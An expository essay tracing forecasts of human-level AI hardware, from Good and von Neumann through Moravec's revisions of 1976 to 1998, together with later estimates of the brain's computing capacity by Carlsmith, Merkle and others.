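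Good concluded that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built within the twentieth century. He presented this as an opinion, and it is a weaker forecast than his guess of 1978. It doesn't follow from the price of neurons or the speed of pulses, because he gave no rate at which either would improve. He expected close cooperation between people and computers to produce impressive results by about 1980, and thought these would encourage large grants. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) still referred to an argument that the machine would come within a few decades.

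### The CDC 6600 and the brain, compared in two ways

The calculation below uses figures from these works to compare the whole brain with the best computer of the mid-1960s. None of the three men did this calculation.

If each of 10¹⁰ neurons can respond 100 times per second, the brain can produce up to 10¹² responses per second. The CDC 6600 had about 400,000 transistors and a clock that ticked ten million times per second. If every transistor switched once at every tick, the machine would perform 4 × 10¹² switching operations per second. By this count, the 6600 matched or slightly exceeded the brain in 1964.

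The CDC 6600 did only about 3 × 10⁶ floating-point operations per second on a well-written program. If one floating-point operation counts as equivalent to one response of a neuron, the 6600 was about 300,000 times too slow to match the brain.

The two counts for the 6600 differ by a factor of more than a million because a floating-point operation uses many transistors for several clock ticks, while much of the rest of the machine is idle or doing something else. In his 1948 lecture, von Neumann broke the multiplication of two ten-digit numbers into about a thousand elementary steps, each multiplying one binary digit by another. Counting these steps gives a figure between the two. At a thousand steps per operation, the 6600 performed about 3 × 10⁹ steps per second, which put the brain ahead by a factor of about 300.

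A forecast depends heavily on which count is used. The last column of this table assumes that computer speed doubles every two years from 1964.

| What the count treats as equal | Brain, per second | CDC 6600, per second | Brain's lead | Computers level in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron's response and a transistor's switching | 10¹² | 4 × 10¹² at most | None | 1964 |
| A neuron's response and one binary step | 10¹² | 3 × 10⁹ | 300 | 1981 |
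| A neuron's response and one FLOP | 10¹² | 3 × 10⁶ | 300,000 | 2001 |
| A synapse's action and one FLOP, with 100 synapses per neuron | 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10⁶ | 30 million | 2014 |

The last row uses the upper end of von Neumann's correction for synapses. Modern counts of a thousand or more synapses per neuron would make the date even later.

The transistor count is the least convincing of these. A transistor switches in response to one controlling signal, whereas a neuron may combine signals from thousands of synapses, so it takes many transistors to do what one neuron does. The 6600's figure is also an upper limit, because most of its transistors did not switch at every clock tick. So is the brain's, because it assumes that every neuron fires as fast as it can recover.

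A FLOP, by contrast, may do more than is needed to imitate a neuron. Von Neumann estimated that nerves transmit quantities with a precision of only two or three decimal digits, while computers of his day worked with ten or twelve. The 6600's arithmetic circuits handled long numbers, and much of that precision would be unnecessary for imitating a neuron. A machine with the same number of transistors, built for short, imprecise numbers, could have done more operations per second and come closer to matching the brain.

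### Forecasts without a brain estimate

The best-known forecasts of the period came from researchers who were writing programs. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, a list of forecasts that proved too early, quotes two by Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found artificial intelligence. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, and in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved "within a generation".

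None of these statements includes a computer's speed or a brain's size. A reader in 1965 therefore could not tell whether Simon thought existing computers were fast enough for any human job or expected much faster ones by 1985. Turing's forecast was easier to examine because he named a storage capacity. If engineers reached 10⁹ bits and the program he predicted still did not exist, he would have either underestimated the storage needed or been too optimistic about programming.

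In 1955, McCarthy, Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and the mathematician Claude Shannon wrote the proposal for the Dartmouth summer workshop on artificial intelligence. They granted that computers might be too slow, and their memories too small, to simulate many of the higher functions of the brain. But they thought the main obstacle was that nobody could write programs that made full use of the machines they had. McCarthy gave Moravec much the same answer in 1976.

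The proposal gave no estimate of the brain's computing capacity to support this ranking of the obstacles. The ranking looks reasonable if computers and brains are compared by transistor count, since the best computer matched the brain on that measure nine years later. By FLOP count, that computer was still 300,000 times slower than the brain, so programs could have been the main obstacle only if a good program needs far less computing than the brain does, as Turing believed.

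## Moravec's estimates from 1976 to 1998

In 1976, Moravec used an estimate of the brain's computing rate and a rate of hardware growth to forecast when affordable hardware would match the brain. He kept revising the forecast for more than twenty years, as his estimate for the brain rose about a hundredfold and the expected date moved from about 1986 to the 2020s.

### The 1976 estimate from vision

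Moravec compared the brain with the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, in two ways. One began with vision. The optic nerve has a million fibres, so he treated what the eye sees as a picture of a million points, or pixels. Neurons near the retina perform simple operations on this picture, such as picking out edges, and each operation uses a thin layer of cells. He estimated that the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, is a thousand times as thick as one such layer. If the cortex computes as intensively as the retina, it has room for a thousand operations on every picture. The eye handles about ten pictures per second, so the visual system performs 10,000 operations per second, each on a million pixels.

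A PDP-10 could do one of these operations by subtracting from each pixel the average brightness around it, which makes edges stand out. Even a carefully hand-coded program needed at least 10 seconds for a picture of 256 × 256 pixels, about a sixteenth of a million, so a million pixels would take 160 seconds. The visual system was therefore 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million, times as fast as the computer. Because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture, Moravec divided this figure by ten and rounded down to get 100,000 PDP-10s.

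The thousand operations is the weakest number in this estimate, because Moravec knew roughly what the first few layers of the visual system compute but assumed that the rest of the cortex does similar work at a similar density. The result also depends on how people write the programs. He noted that programs in interpreted Lisp, a language popular in AI, would need 10 to 100 times as many computers, which would raise the total to between one and ten million.

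### The 1976 estimate from information theory

Moravec also wanted a measure that did not depend on any particular task. He reasoned that a thing that computes a lot changes in complicated and unexpected ways, whereas a rock is predictable and computes almost nothing. Information theory measures unpredictability in bits. He defined a system's compute power (CP) as the information in its next change of state, divided by the time the change takes:

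CP = Σ (−pᵢ log₂ pᵢ) / tᵢ

Here *pᵢ* is the probability of the *i*-th possible next state and *tᵢ* is the time needed to reach it. If all *N* possible next states are equally likely and take the same time *t* to reach, the formula becomes CP = log₂(*N*) / *t*.

In one microsecond, the PDP-10 could carry out any of 2⁵ instructions, using any of 2⁴ registers and any of 2¹⁸ memory locations. That makes 2²⁷ possibilities, or 27 bits per microsecond, which is 27 × 10⁶ bits per second. This is too high, because a program often reaches the same state when its instructions are carried out in a different order. Moravec corrected for this by assuming that the order never matters. The million instructions carried out in one second can be arranged in 1,000,000! orders, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is 18.5 × 10⁶. Subtracting this from 27 × 10⁶ leaves 8.5 × 10⁶ bits per second.

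Moravec assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each of which is either firing or not and can change once per millisecond. The number of possible next states is then 2 to the power of 40 billion, so the brain's compute power is 40 × 10⁹ bits divided by 10⁻³ seconds, or 40 × 10¹² bits per second. This is 4.7 million times the PDP-10's figure, though he described it as about a million times.

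Moravec rated the brain as if every neuron could switch independently, but he rated the PDP-10 only on its ability to execute instructions. He noted that the computer's components would provide far more compute power if engineers could rewire them for each new task. In his example, 100,000 devices that switch every 100 nanoseconds have a compute power of 10¹² bits per second, which would cut the brain's lead from a factor of millions to a factor of 40. Much of the millionfold gap therefore comes from using a general-purpose computer. Moravec kept the larger gap because rewiring is impractical. *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978) explains that one person can write in a few days a program that might take months to build as a circuit.

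The formula also has a flaw that better data would not fix. It measures unpredictability, and random bits are as unpredictable as possible. By this measure, forty billion random-bit generators, each producing one bit per millisecond, would have exactly the computing power that Moravec assigned to the brain.

Moravec found the agreement between his two methods reassuring. In *The Endless Frontier* he put the visual cortex at about ten percent of the brain, so 100,000 PDP-10s for vision implied a million for the whole brain. But the agreement results partly from his allowances and rounding. Without them, the vision method gives 16 million PDP-10s and the information method gives 4.7 million.

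### A price curve and a date of 1986

To estimate when computing power equal to a million PDP-10s would be available, Moravec plotted the price of a transistor. It cost $100 in 1951, $10 in 1957, $1 in 1960, 8 cents in 1965 and a twentieth of a cent in a 1976 pocket calculator. He read this as a tenfold fall every five years, including gains in speed and reliability. At that rate, price-performance (operations per second per dollar) doubles about every 18 months.

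Moravec expected prices to fall faster than usual at first. When a component becomes cheap enough for a mass market, competition and large production runs can cut its price a hundredfold in five years. He thought this had happened with transistor radios and was happening with calculators. Microprocessors were about to go into washing machines, televisions and cars. He predicted that the cost of computing would fall by a factor of 100 in the next five years and by the usual factor of 10 in the five after that, or a thousandfold in all.

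In 1976, about $1,000 bought an LSI-11, a small computer, with enough memory to make it only somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10. A million LSI-11s would match the brain and cost $1 billion. The price of that much computing power would fall a thousandfold, to $1 million, by about 1986. Without the burst of faster progress, it would be $10 million in 1986 and would not reach $1 million until 1991.

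Moravec also designed a network that would let a million computers work together. Each computer would send messages labelled with a destination and a priority. The network would sort the messages by destination, deliver to each computer the most urgent message addressed to it, and notify the senders which messages had got through. The cost per computer would grow with the square of the logarithm of the number of computers, so a network for a million machines would cost only four times as much per machine as a network for a thousand.

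### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy doubted that even a billion times the computing power, a thousand times more than Moravec had asked for, would be enough. His doubt was about the field's ideas, so no correction to the brain estimate could answer it.

In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy thought that existing computers, if well programmed, could reach human-level intelligence but only "perhaps" human-level vision, the one ability for which Moravec had a calculation. McCarthy's only calculation, of how long a computer would need to process one picture fully, used Moravec's estimates. He did dispute Moravec's allowance for work that a program can skip, which had reduced the gap from 1.6 million to 100,000. McCarthy demanded "more than a factor of 16". If a program had needed to do only a thousandth of the work, the gap would have fallen to 1,600.

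In 1976, Moravec called the claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known "simply false". *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), a revision of the essay for a wider audience, kept that sentence unchanged and added an example from his own work, a program that steered a vehicle around obstacles by television camera. The program took several minutes to process each picture. He often could not tell whether a change had helped until it had processed tens of pictures, which took hours. Many promising ideas would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100, so a single test would have taken days or weeks. This is good evidence that slow computers held back his research, but it doesn't show that anyone had a method that would work on a faster one.

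McCarthy also disputed Moravec's argument from evolution. Moravec had pointed out that considerable intelligence evolved separately in octopuses, birds and mammals, and concluded that it could not be very hard to build. McCarthy replied that evolution had apparently spent most of its two billion years on the lower levels of life, and that a designer can use methods that evolution cannot. Moravec still used the pace of evolution to predict a date in *The Endless Frontier*. He counted about 300 million years from the first neurons to worms, a similar time from worms to simple vertebrates, and 300 million more to humans. Technology had produced electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and what he called semi-intelligent machines by 1980, so he expected "truly smart machines" by 2010. The thirty-year steps depend entirely on which inventions he chose to match with which animals.

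### How the estimates changed

The table shows the computing power Moravec thought necessary, the price he had in mind, and when he expected hardware of that power at that price. The 1988 row comes from his later description of his book *Mind Children*.

| Year | Brain estimate | Method | Machine price | Date for the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | A million PDP-10s, about 10¹² operations/s | Layers of visual cortex; switching of neurons | $1 million | About 1986 |
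| 1978 | The same | The same | $10 million | By the 21st century |
| 1988 | 10¹³ operations/s | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ operations/s | Retina, scaled up by volume | $1,000 | The 2020s (about 2030, as he recalled in 2004) |

The 1978 row comes from *The Endless Frontier*, where Moravec no longer relied on the burst of faster progress and started from supercomputers instead of small computers. He estimated that 10,000 supercomputers at $10 million each, or $100 billion in total, would match the brain. A tenfold fall in price every five years would bring this down to $10 million in twenty years. The starting price was a hundred times higher than in the 1976 essay because supercomputers cost far more per operation than small computers. This difference alone delayed the date by ten years.

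Moravec's recollections of the early forecast differ from what he wrote at the time. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled proposing an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon programme that would take about ten years and cost a few billion dollars. The preface to his 1998 book likewise describes the 1978 article as a call for someone to invest billions. The 1976 and 1978 texts, however, put the cost of matching the brain at $1 million after ten years of falling prices. The larger sum is closer to the cost of a million small computers at 1976 prices.

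Moravec attributed the later changes to AI's limited budgets. By the end of the 1970s it was clear to him that nobody would fund an AI Apollo project, and by the mid-1980s even a supercomputer for AI seemed unlikely. He therefore forecast when ordinary researchers or consumers could afford the hardware, which moved the date later even though prices kept falling. If prices fall tenfold every five years, going from a $1 million machine to a $1,000 one adds fifteen years, and raising the brain estimate from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ adds another ten.

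### The retina calculation of 1998

Moravec based his 1998 estimate on the retina because biologists understood it well and robot programs did similar work. The calculation has four steps:

1. Each of the million fibres in the optic nerve reports on its own patch of the image, detecting an edge or a movement.
2. The retina does this about ten times per second, which makes 10 million detections per second.
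3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one comparable detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching it takes 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

The first three steps give almost the same result as the 1976 essay. In 1976, one operation on a million pixels took 160 seconds on a computer that did roughly a million instructions per second, which is about 160 instructions per pixel. Processing ten such pictures per second would require 1,600 MIPS. Moravec's figure for the retina hardly changed in 22 years, so nearly all the growth in his estimate for the brain came from how he scaled up from the retina to the brain.

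The rate of ten detections per second is questionable. Moravec noted in 1976 that the eye uses special operations to detect faster flicker. *Brain limits*, an essay on computer scientist Ralph Merkle's website, also assumes about 100 additions per computation but repeats each computation 100 times per second, so its estimate of the retina's computing power is ten times as high. Moravec based the figure of 100 instructions on his long experience with robot vision, and it is probably the best-supported number in the calculation. But it covers only edge and motion detection, so the estimate is too low if the retina does other useful work.

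This method has the advantage of not depending on how neurons work internally. When a reader suggested that tiny structures inside neurons might also compute, Moravec replied that his comparison was with the retina as a whole and so included every mechanism that contributed to its output. This is a good answer for the retina, but it applies to the rest of the brain only if the rest works in the same way. Moravec states this assumption in *ripples and puddles*, where he writes that most of the brain is still mysterious but that its neurons all seem to work about as hard as those that handle vision.

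The size ratio is much less certain. The 1998 paper describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which gives it a volume of at most 0.05 cubic centimetres. Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, an article from 1999, makes it two centimetres across. There he counted only the tenth of a millimetre that holds image-processing circuits, and compared its weight with the brain's. His figures support several different ratios:

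| Basis for scaling | Retina | Brain | Ratio | Operations per second for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | 10⁸ | 10¹¹ | 1,000 | 10¹² |
| Volume, with the 1999 dimensions | 0.16 cm³ | 1,500 cm³ | 10,000 | 10¹³ |
| Volume, with the 1998 dimensions | 0.05 cm³ or less | 1,500 cm³ | 30,000 or more | 3 × 10¹³ or more |
| Weight of processing circuits | 0.02 g | 1,500 g | 75,000 | 7.5 × 10¹³ |
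| Ratio stated in 1998 | – | – | 100,000 | 10¹⁴ |

The row for neurons uses the counts in the 1998 paper and is ten times lower than the figure in *Mind Children*, which requires a brain-to-retina ratio of 10,000. Moravec's counts for the retina varied, and his 1978 count of 20 million neurons would make the ratio 5,000.

The computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg objected to scaling by volume in *PEER COMMENTARY ON MORAVEC'S PAPER*, a 1998 set of readers' comments. He preferred to count neurons, because the retina and the brain have different structures, and estimated that the brain was equivalent to 1,000 to 10,000 retinas. He concluded that Moravec's estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. But his numbers give 1 to 10 million MIPS, which would make Moravec's 100 million too large.

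Moravec defended his use of volume on evolutionary grounds. Two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice the size, so he expected evolution to get the most computing out of each unit of volume, regardless of the number of cells. He agreed that the retina was atypical. Sight matters so much that evolution may have packed an unusual amount of computing into it, which would make his estimate for the brain too high. But the retina also has to be thin and transparent, and tissue without those constraints might have evolved better designs, which would make the estimate too low. Although one of his two methods in 1976 had been to count switching events, he later dismissed such counts, arguing that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it".

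Scaling by volume implies that an average neuron in the brain does a hundred times as much computation as one in the retina. The retina's 1,000 MIPS works out to 10 instructions per second for each of its 100 million neurons, and the brain's 100 million MIPS to 1,000 per neuron. Moravec's explanation was that brain neurons tend to be much larger. He conceded that 1,000 instructions per second were probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 precisely timed pulses in that time. His estimate was for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

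Moravec found some support in the brain's memory. If each of its 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. At the usual ratio of about one megabyte per MIPS, a computer with that much memory would run at about 100 million MIPS, which matches his estimate. The support is weak because he simply assumed one byte per synapse, and because the ratio of memory to speed reflects what customers find convenient to buy. By his own account, video processors have many more MIPS per megabyte than usual, and data libraries have far fewer.

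### The Deep Blue check

In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match, and Moravec used the result to test his estimate. Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions per second with 256 specialised chips. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so an ordinary computer would have needed 200 million × 16,000, or 3.2 × 10¹², instructions per second to match it. Moravec rounded this to 3 million MIPS, about one thirtieth of his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain.

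The machine and Kasparov played about equally well, so by this argument his brain was equivalent to 3 million MIPS at chess. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov, perhaps the best player ever, could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and he concluded that the match supported the retina estimate.

But Moravec got the 1/30 figure for Kasparov's efficiency by dividing Deep Blue's rating by the estimate he was testing, and then judged the answer reasonable. He had no independent measurement to compare it with. With the *Mind Children* figure of 10¹³, the efficiency would have been about 1/3, which is also believable for a man who had devoted his life to chess. With 10¹⁶ it would have been about 1/3,000, and one could explain that by saying brains did not evolve to play chess. The check can rule out only estimates below 3 million MIPS, because those would make Kasparov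 more than 100 percent efficient.

Even that lower limit depends on Deep Blue's method. The machine searched an average of fourteen half-moves ahead and did not form plans as people do. If programmers found a way to play equally well while examining a hundredth as many positions, Kasparov's chess would be rated at only 30,000 MIPS and his efficiency would fall to 1/3,000, although his brain had not changed. The results also vary greatly by task. Moravec rated a person's general calculation ability at less than a millionth of a MIPS, which puts the brain's efficiency at arithmetic below one part in 10¹⁴. A method that gives 1/30 for chess and less than 1/10¹⁴ for arithmetic cannot confirm a single figure for the whole brain.

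### From 100 million MIPS to the 2020s

By the late 1990s, Moravec had data on about 150 computers going back to 1900. According to *Power and Presence* (Moravec 1998), computing power doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every year by the time he wrote. Personal computers delivered a little over 100 MIPS in 1997, so reaching 100 million MIPS required a millionfold increase, or twenty doublings. They would get there in 2017 at one doubling per year, in 2027 at one every 18 months, and in 2037 at one every two years. His forecast of the 2020s therefore assumed that growth would continue at roughly the pace of the previous two decades.

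Moravec expected chip engineers to object to his forecasts, and he answered that earlier warnings about the limits of miniaturization had been wrong. In the mid-1970s, many experienced engineers had warned that components three micrometres across were close to the limit, but progress then sped up. When similar warnings appeared in 1996, he replied that laboratories already had candidate replacements, including components that use the quantum effects that disrupt ordinary transistors. The failure of past warnings does not by itself show that the next one will be wrong.

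The date also depends on what someone is willing to pay. In a simple model he made for Hanson, Moravec assumed that a workstation cost $100,000 a year with full support, started at 100 MIPS, and doubled in power every year at the same cost. Human-level AI would then arrive in year 20. If a funder dismissed all but ten of a thousand researchers and gave each of the ten a $10 million machine, the computing power would be available in year 14. Spending a hundred times as much per machine would save only six years, and Moravec doubted that ten people could do all the necessary trial and error in that time.

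In the model, computing power alone determines the date, and Hanson questioned the evidence for this assumption. Moravec had cited vision, chess, speech and handwriting as fields where programs improved as computers got faster. Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they expected processor speed to hold them back. They had instead chosen problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, and faster computers might help little with those. Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormously powerful computers, but he still thought computing power determined the rate of progress under the conditions of the time.

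In 1998, he gave three different dates for machines with human abilities. Replying to a reader in April, he wrote of working "towards AI around 2020". In May, Moravec (1998) projected in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* that $1,000 computers would have humanlike competence in forty years, or about 2038. In the paper, he allowed about half a century. The first date is close to when his yearly-doubling model predicts the hardware would be available. The other two leave ten years or more after the hardware arrives for building the machines.

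The forty-year figure came from Moravec's plan for four generations of robots, one per decade. *Rise of the Robots* gives the first generation the abilities of a lizard and 5,000 MIPS, in about 2010. The second would have 100,000 MIPS and learn like a mouse, and the third would have 5 million MIPS and rehearse actions in its imagination, as a monkey might. A robot with human intelligence and 100 million MIPS would follow by 2040. That thirty-year increase requires computing power to double only every 2.1 years, so the schedule could still be met after a slowdown that would have made his hardware forecast wrong. In the preface, Moravec judged his timetable "probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run".

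## Later estimates of the brain's computing capacity

Moravec scaled up from one piece of nerve tissue, but most researchers who estimate the brain's computing capacity start from the whole brain. They usually count the signals that pass between neurons and multiply by the number of operations needed to imitate each one. Others estimate how much computation a biological simulation would need, how many operations the brain's energy supply could power, or how much information the brain moves. The results range from about 10¹² to 10⁴³ operations per second, mostly because researchers disagree about how much of the biology a computer would have to copy.

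Carlsmith sorts the estimates into four groups by method. The mechanistic method adds up the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms and gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The functional method, which Moravec used, scales up from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. Applied to the retina, it gives 10¹² to 10²⁰. The limit method divides the brain's power by the least energy an operation can use and gives an upper bound of around 10²². The communication method starts from the amount of communication between neurons and gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷.

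### Counting signals between neurons

Each spike that reaches a synapse counts as one signal. A researcher multiplies the number of neurons by the synapses per neuron and the average number of spikes per second to get the number of signals per second, then multiplies that by the operations needed to reproduce each signal's effect. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, assumed 10¹⁵ synapses that each receive 10 impulses per second, which gives 10¹⁶ synapse operations per second. The table compares this with Bostrom's high estimate, counting each of his five bits per signal as one operation, and with the lowest and highest inputs in Carlsmith's range.

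| Estimate | Synapses | Signals per synapse per second | Operations per signal | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 1 | 10¹³ |
| Merkle | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 1 | 10¹⁶ |
| Carlsmith, high | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 100 | 10¹⁷ |
| Bostrom | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 | 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he gives as 10¹⁷ |

These estimates differ most in the firing rate they assume, and both older figures are probably too high. Spikes use a lot of energy. Lennie (2003), whom Carlsmith cites, estimated that cortical neurons average only 0.16 spikes per second. At 1.8 spikes per second, neurons would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13, more than the whole body. Researchers may have overestimated the rate because their electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. At one spike per second, Merkle's estimate falls to 10¹⁵ and Bostrom's to 2.5 × 10¹⁵.

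In the simplest model, a signal raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by the synaptic weight, which takes one addition to compute. Estimates of the information in a synaptic weight run from a quarter of a bit to about five bits, so Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough, whereas a standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers. But at a real synapse the effect builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and by one published estimate, modeling that alone takes 40 operations. Carlsmith's high figure of 100 covers this and leaves room for other complications.

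These calculations count a synapse only when a spike arrives. Some simulations instead update every synapse once per millisecond, even when no spike has arrived. At one operation per update, that takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Carlsmith regards the idle updates as an engineering problem and leaves them out, but he acknowledges that his estimate could be a few orders of magnitude too low if they are necessary.

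He lists nine published estimates of this kind, from 10¹² to 10¹⁷. They all count signals at synapses and differ mainly in how many synapses and spikes they assume. Their rough agreement is weak evidence, because all nine are wrong if signals at synapses are the wrong thing to count.

### How much of a neuron to model

A model must also work out when each neuron fires, which takes about as much computation as processing the synapses. The brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but most models update each neuron a thousand times per second or more, while a synapse receives a spike about once a second or less. The amount of computation needed for neurons depends on the model.

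| Model of one neuron | Operations | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 per 10 ms | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's spiking model | 13 per ms | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | 120 per 0.1 ms | 10¹⁷ |
| Deep network that imitates a detailed cortical neuron | About 10⁷ per ms | 10²¹ |
| Detailed biophysical model of such a neuron | Perhaps 10¹⁰ per ms | 10²⁴ |

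The Hodgkin–Huxley model is a classic set of equations for the currents that flow through a neuron's membrane. Carlsmith thinks it is more detailed than necessary and uses the amount of computation it requires as his high figure. Izhikevich claims that his own model, which has only two equations, can reproduce the same behaviour with about a hundredth of the computation.

Experiments cannot yet settle which model is good enough. In laboratory tests, simplified models have predicted 60 to 82 percent of the predictable spikes in pyramidal neurons, a common type of cell in the cortex. But the experimenters injected current straight into the cell body, which bypasses any processing in the dendrites. Nobody can record or stimulate all of a neuron's synapses at once. In most of the brain, researchers also don't know what task a neuron helps perform, so they can't tell whether the spikes a model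 misses matter.

Dendrites are the main reason to suspect that the simple models leave out too much, because they can produce their own spikes and combine inputs in complicated ways. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained an artificial network to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. They needed seven layers of 128 channels each, which requires about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for a single neuron. When they removed the currents from one type of receptor, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

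This result suggests that dendrites might matter a great deal, but it doesn't show that the brain needs 10²¹ FLOP/s. The network imitated another model rather than a living cell, and Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network might be enough. A system can also be hard to predict without doing any useful computing. Carlsmith points out that a hurricane can't do the work of the supercomputer that may be needed to predict it. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed the better test of teaching a single cortical neuron to recognise handwritten digits. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

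Dario Amodei, another of the foundation's advisers, argued that the shape of dendrites limits the computation needed to model them. If a model adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies one more complex operation that takes 10 FLOPs, the total is 1,010. If the model instead divides the inputs among ten branches, each with its own complex operation, and combines the results at the cell body, the total rises only to 1,120. A branching tree cannot have more branches than inputs, so the total can rise at most about elevenfold. The argument is weaker if the model handles synapses only when spikes arrive but must update the branches every millisecond. In that case, a few hundred branches could multiply the total by a hundred or more.

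Learning requires more computation because synaptic weights change with experience. Simple rules that strengthen or weaken a synapse based on activity on either side of it take perhaps three to five operations per update. Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations per signal for learning, which leaves his range unchanged, but he considers this one of his largest uncertainties.

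Carlsmith adds nothing for the brain's other ways of signalling. Chemicals that diffuse between cells are slow and act on whole groups of neurons, and a cell may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of them. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses only 3 percent as much energy as a neuron. The case for omitting electrical synapses, where current flows directly from cell to cell, is less clear. A model may have to update them every millisecond, so even if they were a thousand times rarer than chemical synapses, they could take as much computation to simulate. Carlsmith leaves electrical synapses out mainly because neuroscientists seem to treat them as minor.

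### Simulating the brain in finer detail

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation estimates the computing capacity needed for a more demanding goal, copying a brain in software closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The estimates, which Carlsmith reports, depend on the smallest thing the simulation represents.

| Level of detail | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
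| Individual spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| The metabolome, the small molecules that take part in a cell's chemistry | 10²⁵ |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, most participants seemed to think that the level of detail needed to emulate a brain was between spiking neurons and the metabolome. The computing power required at those two levels differs by a factor of ten million, or about 46 years of progress if computing power doubles every two years. Participants in such a workshop are also not a typical sample of neuroscientists.

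The roadmap's figures are very rough. Carlsmith notes that the entry for spiking neurons seems inconsistent with the method used for the other entries. A simulation that updates 10¹⁵ synapses a thousand times per second, with 10 operations per update, needs 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, ten times the listed figure.

Researchers who built large simulations arrived at similar totals. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2009) estimated that a human-scale simulation would need more than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s to run in real time. They updated neurons at every time step but synapses only when spikes arrived. Izhikevich estimated that a real-time simulation would take about a million processors, each running at 384 billion cycles per second, or roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ cycles per second. The neuroscientist Henry Markram estimated that a very detailed simulation would need 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and a molecular one 4 × 10²⁹.

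These figures give the computing power needed to run particular models, and running a model at full speed does not make it behave like a brain. Stephen Larson, who works on the OpenWorm project to simulate *C. elegans*, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does. Computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle.

### Limits from energy

Merkle also estimated the brain's capacity from its energy use. An impulse in an insulated axon jumps between gaps in the insulation about a millimetre apart. Each jump discharges the membrane, which acts as a capacitor of about 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads at 0.11 volts. The energy of a jump is half the capacitance times the square of the voltage, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. The brain uses about 25 watts, and Merkle assumed that 10 of these go to useful computation. Ten watts is enough for 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps per second.

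To convert jumps into synapse operations, he needed the distance between synapses. A person recognises an image in about a tenth of a second, which leaves time for at most 100 synapses in a row. He assumed that a signal travels about 100 millimetres in that time, which gave him one synapse per millimetre and therefore 2 × 10¹⁵ synapse operations per second.

This spacing is inconsistent with his own figure of 10¹⁵ synapses. At one per millimetre, the brain would need 10¹² metres of axon. Even if the axon were only a micrometre thick, it would fill most of a cubic metre, about 500 times the volume of the brain. Merkle had estimated how many synapses a signal crosses one after another, but an axon branches and reaches thousands of other neurons. The same energy could therefore power many more synapse operations than he calculated. He combined his energy-based result with his signal count and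 a version of the retina method, and concluded that the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁶ operations per second.

Physics sets a much higher limit that does not depend on how neurons work. By Landauer's principle, any device that erases one bit must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Sandberg's 2016 estimate was higher, at 1.6 × 10²², because he used 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, which appears to be too low.

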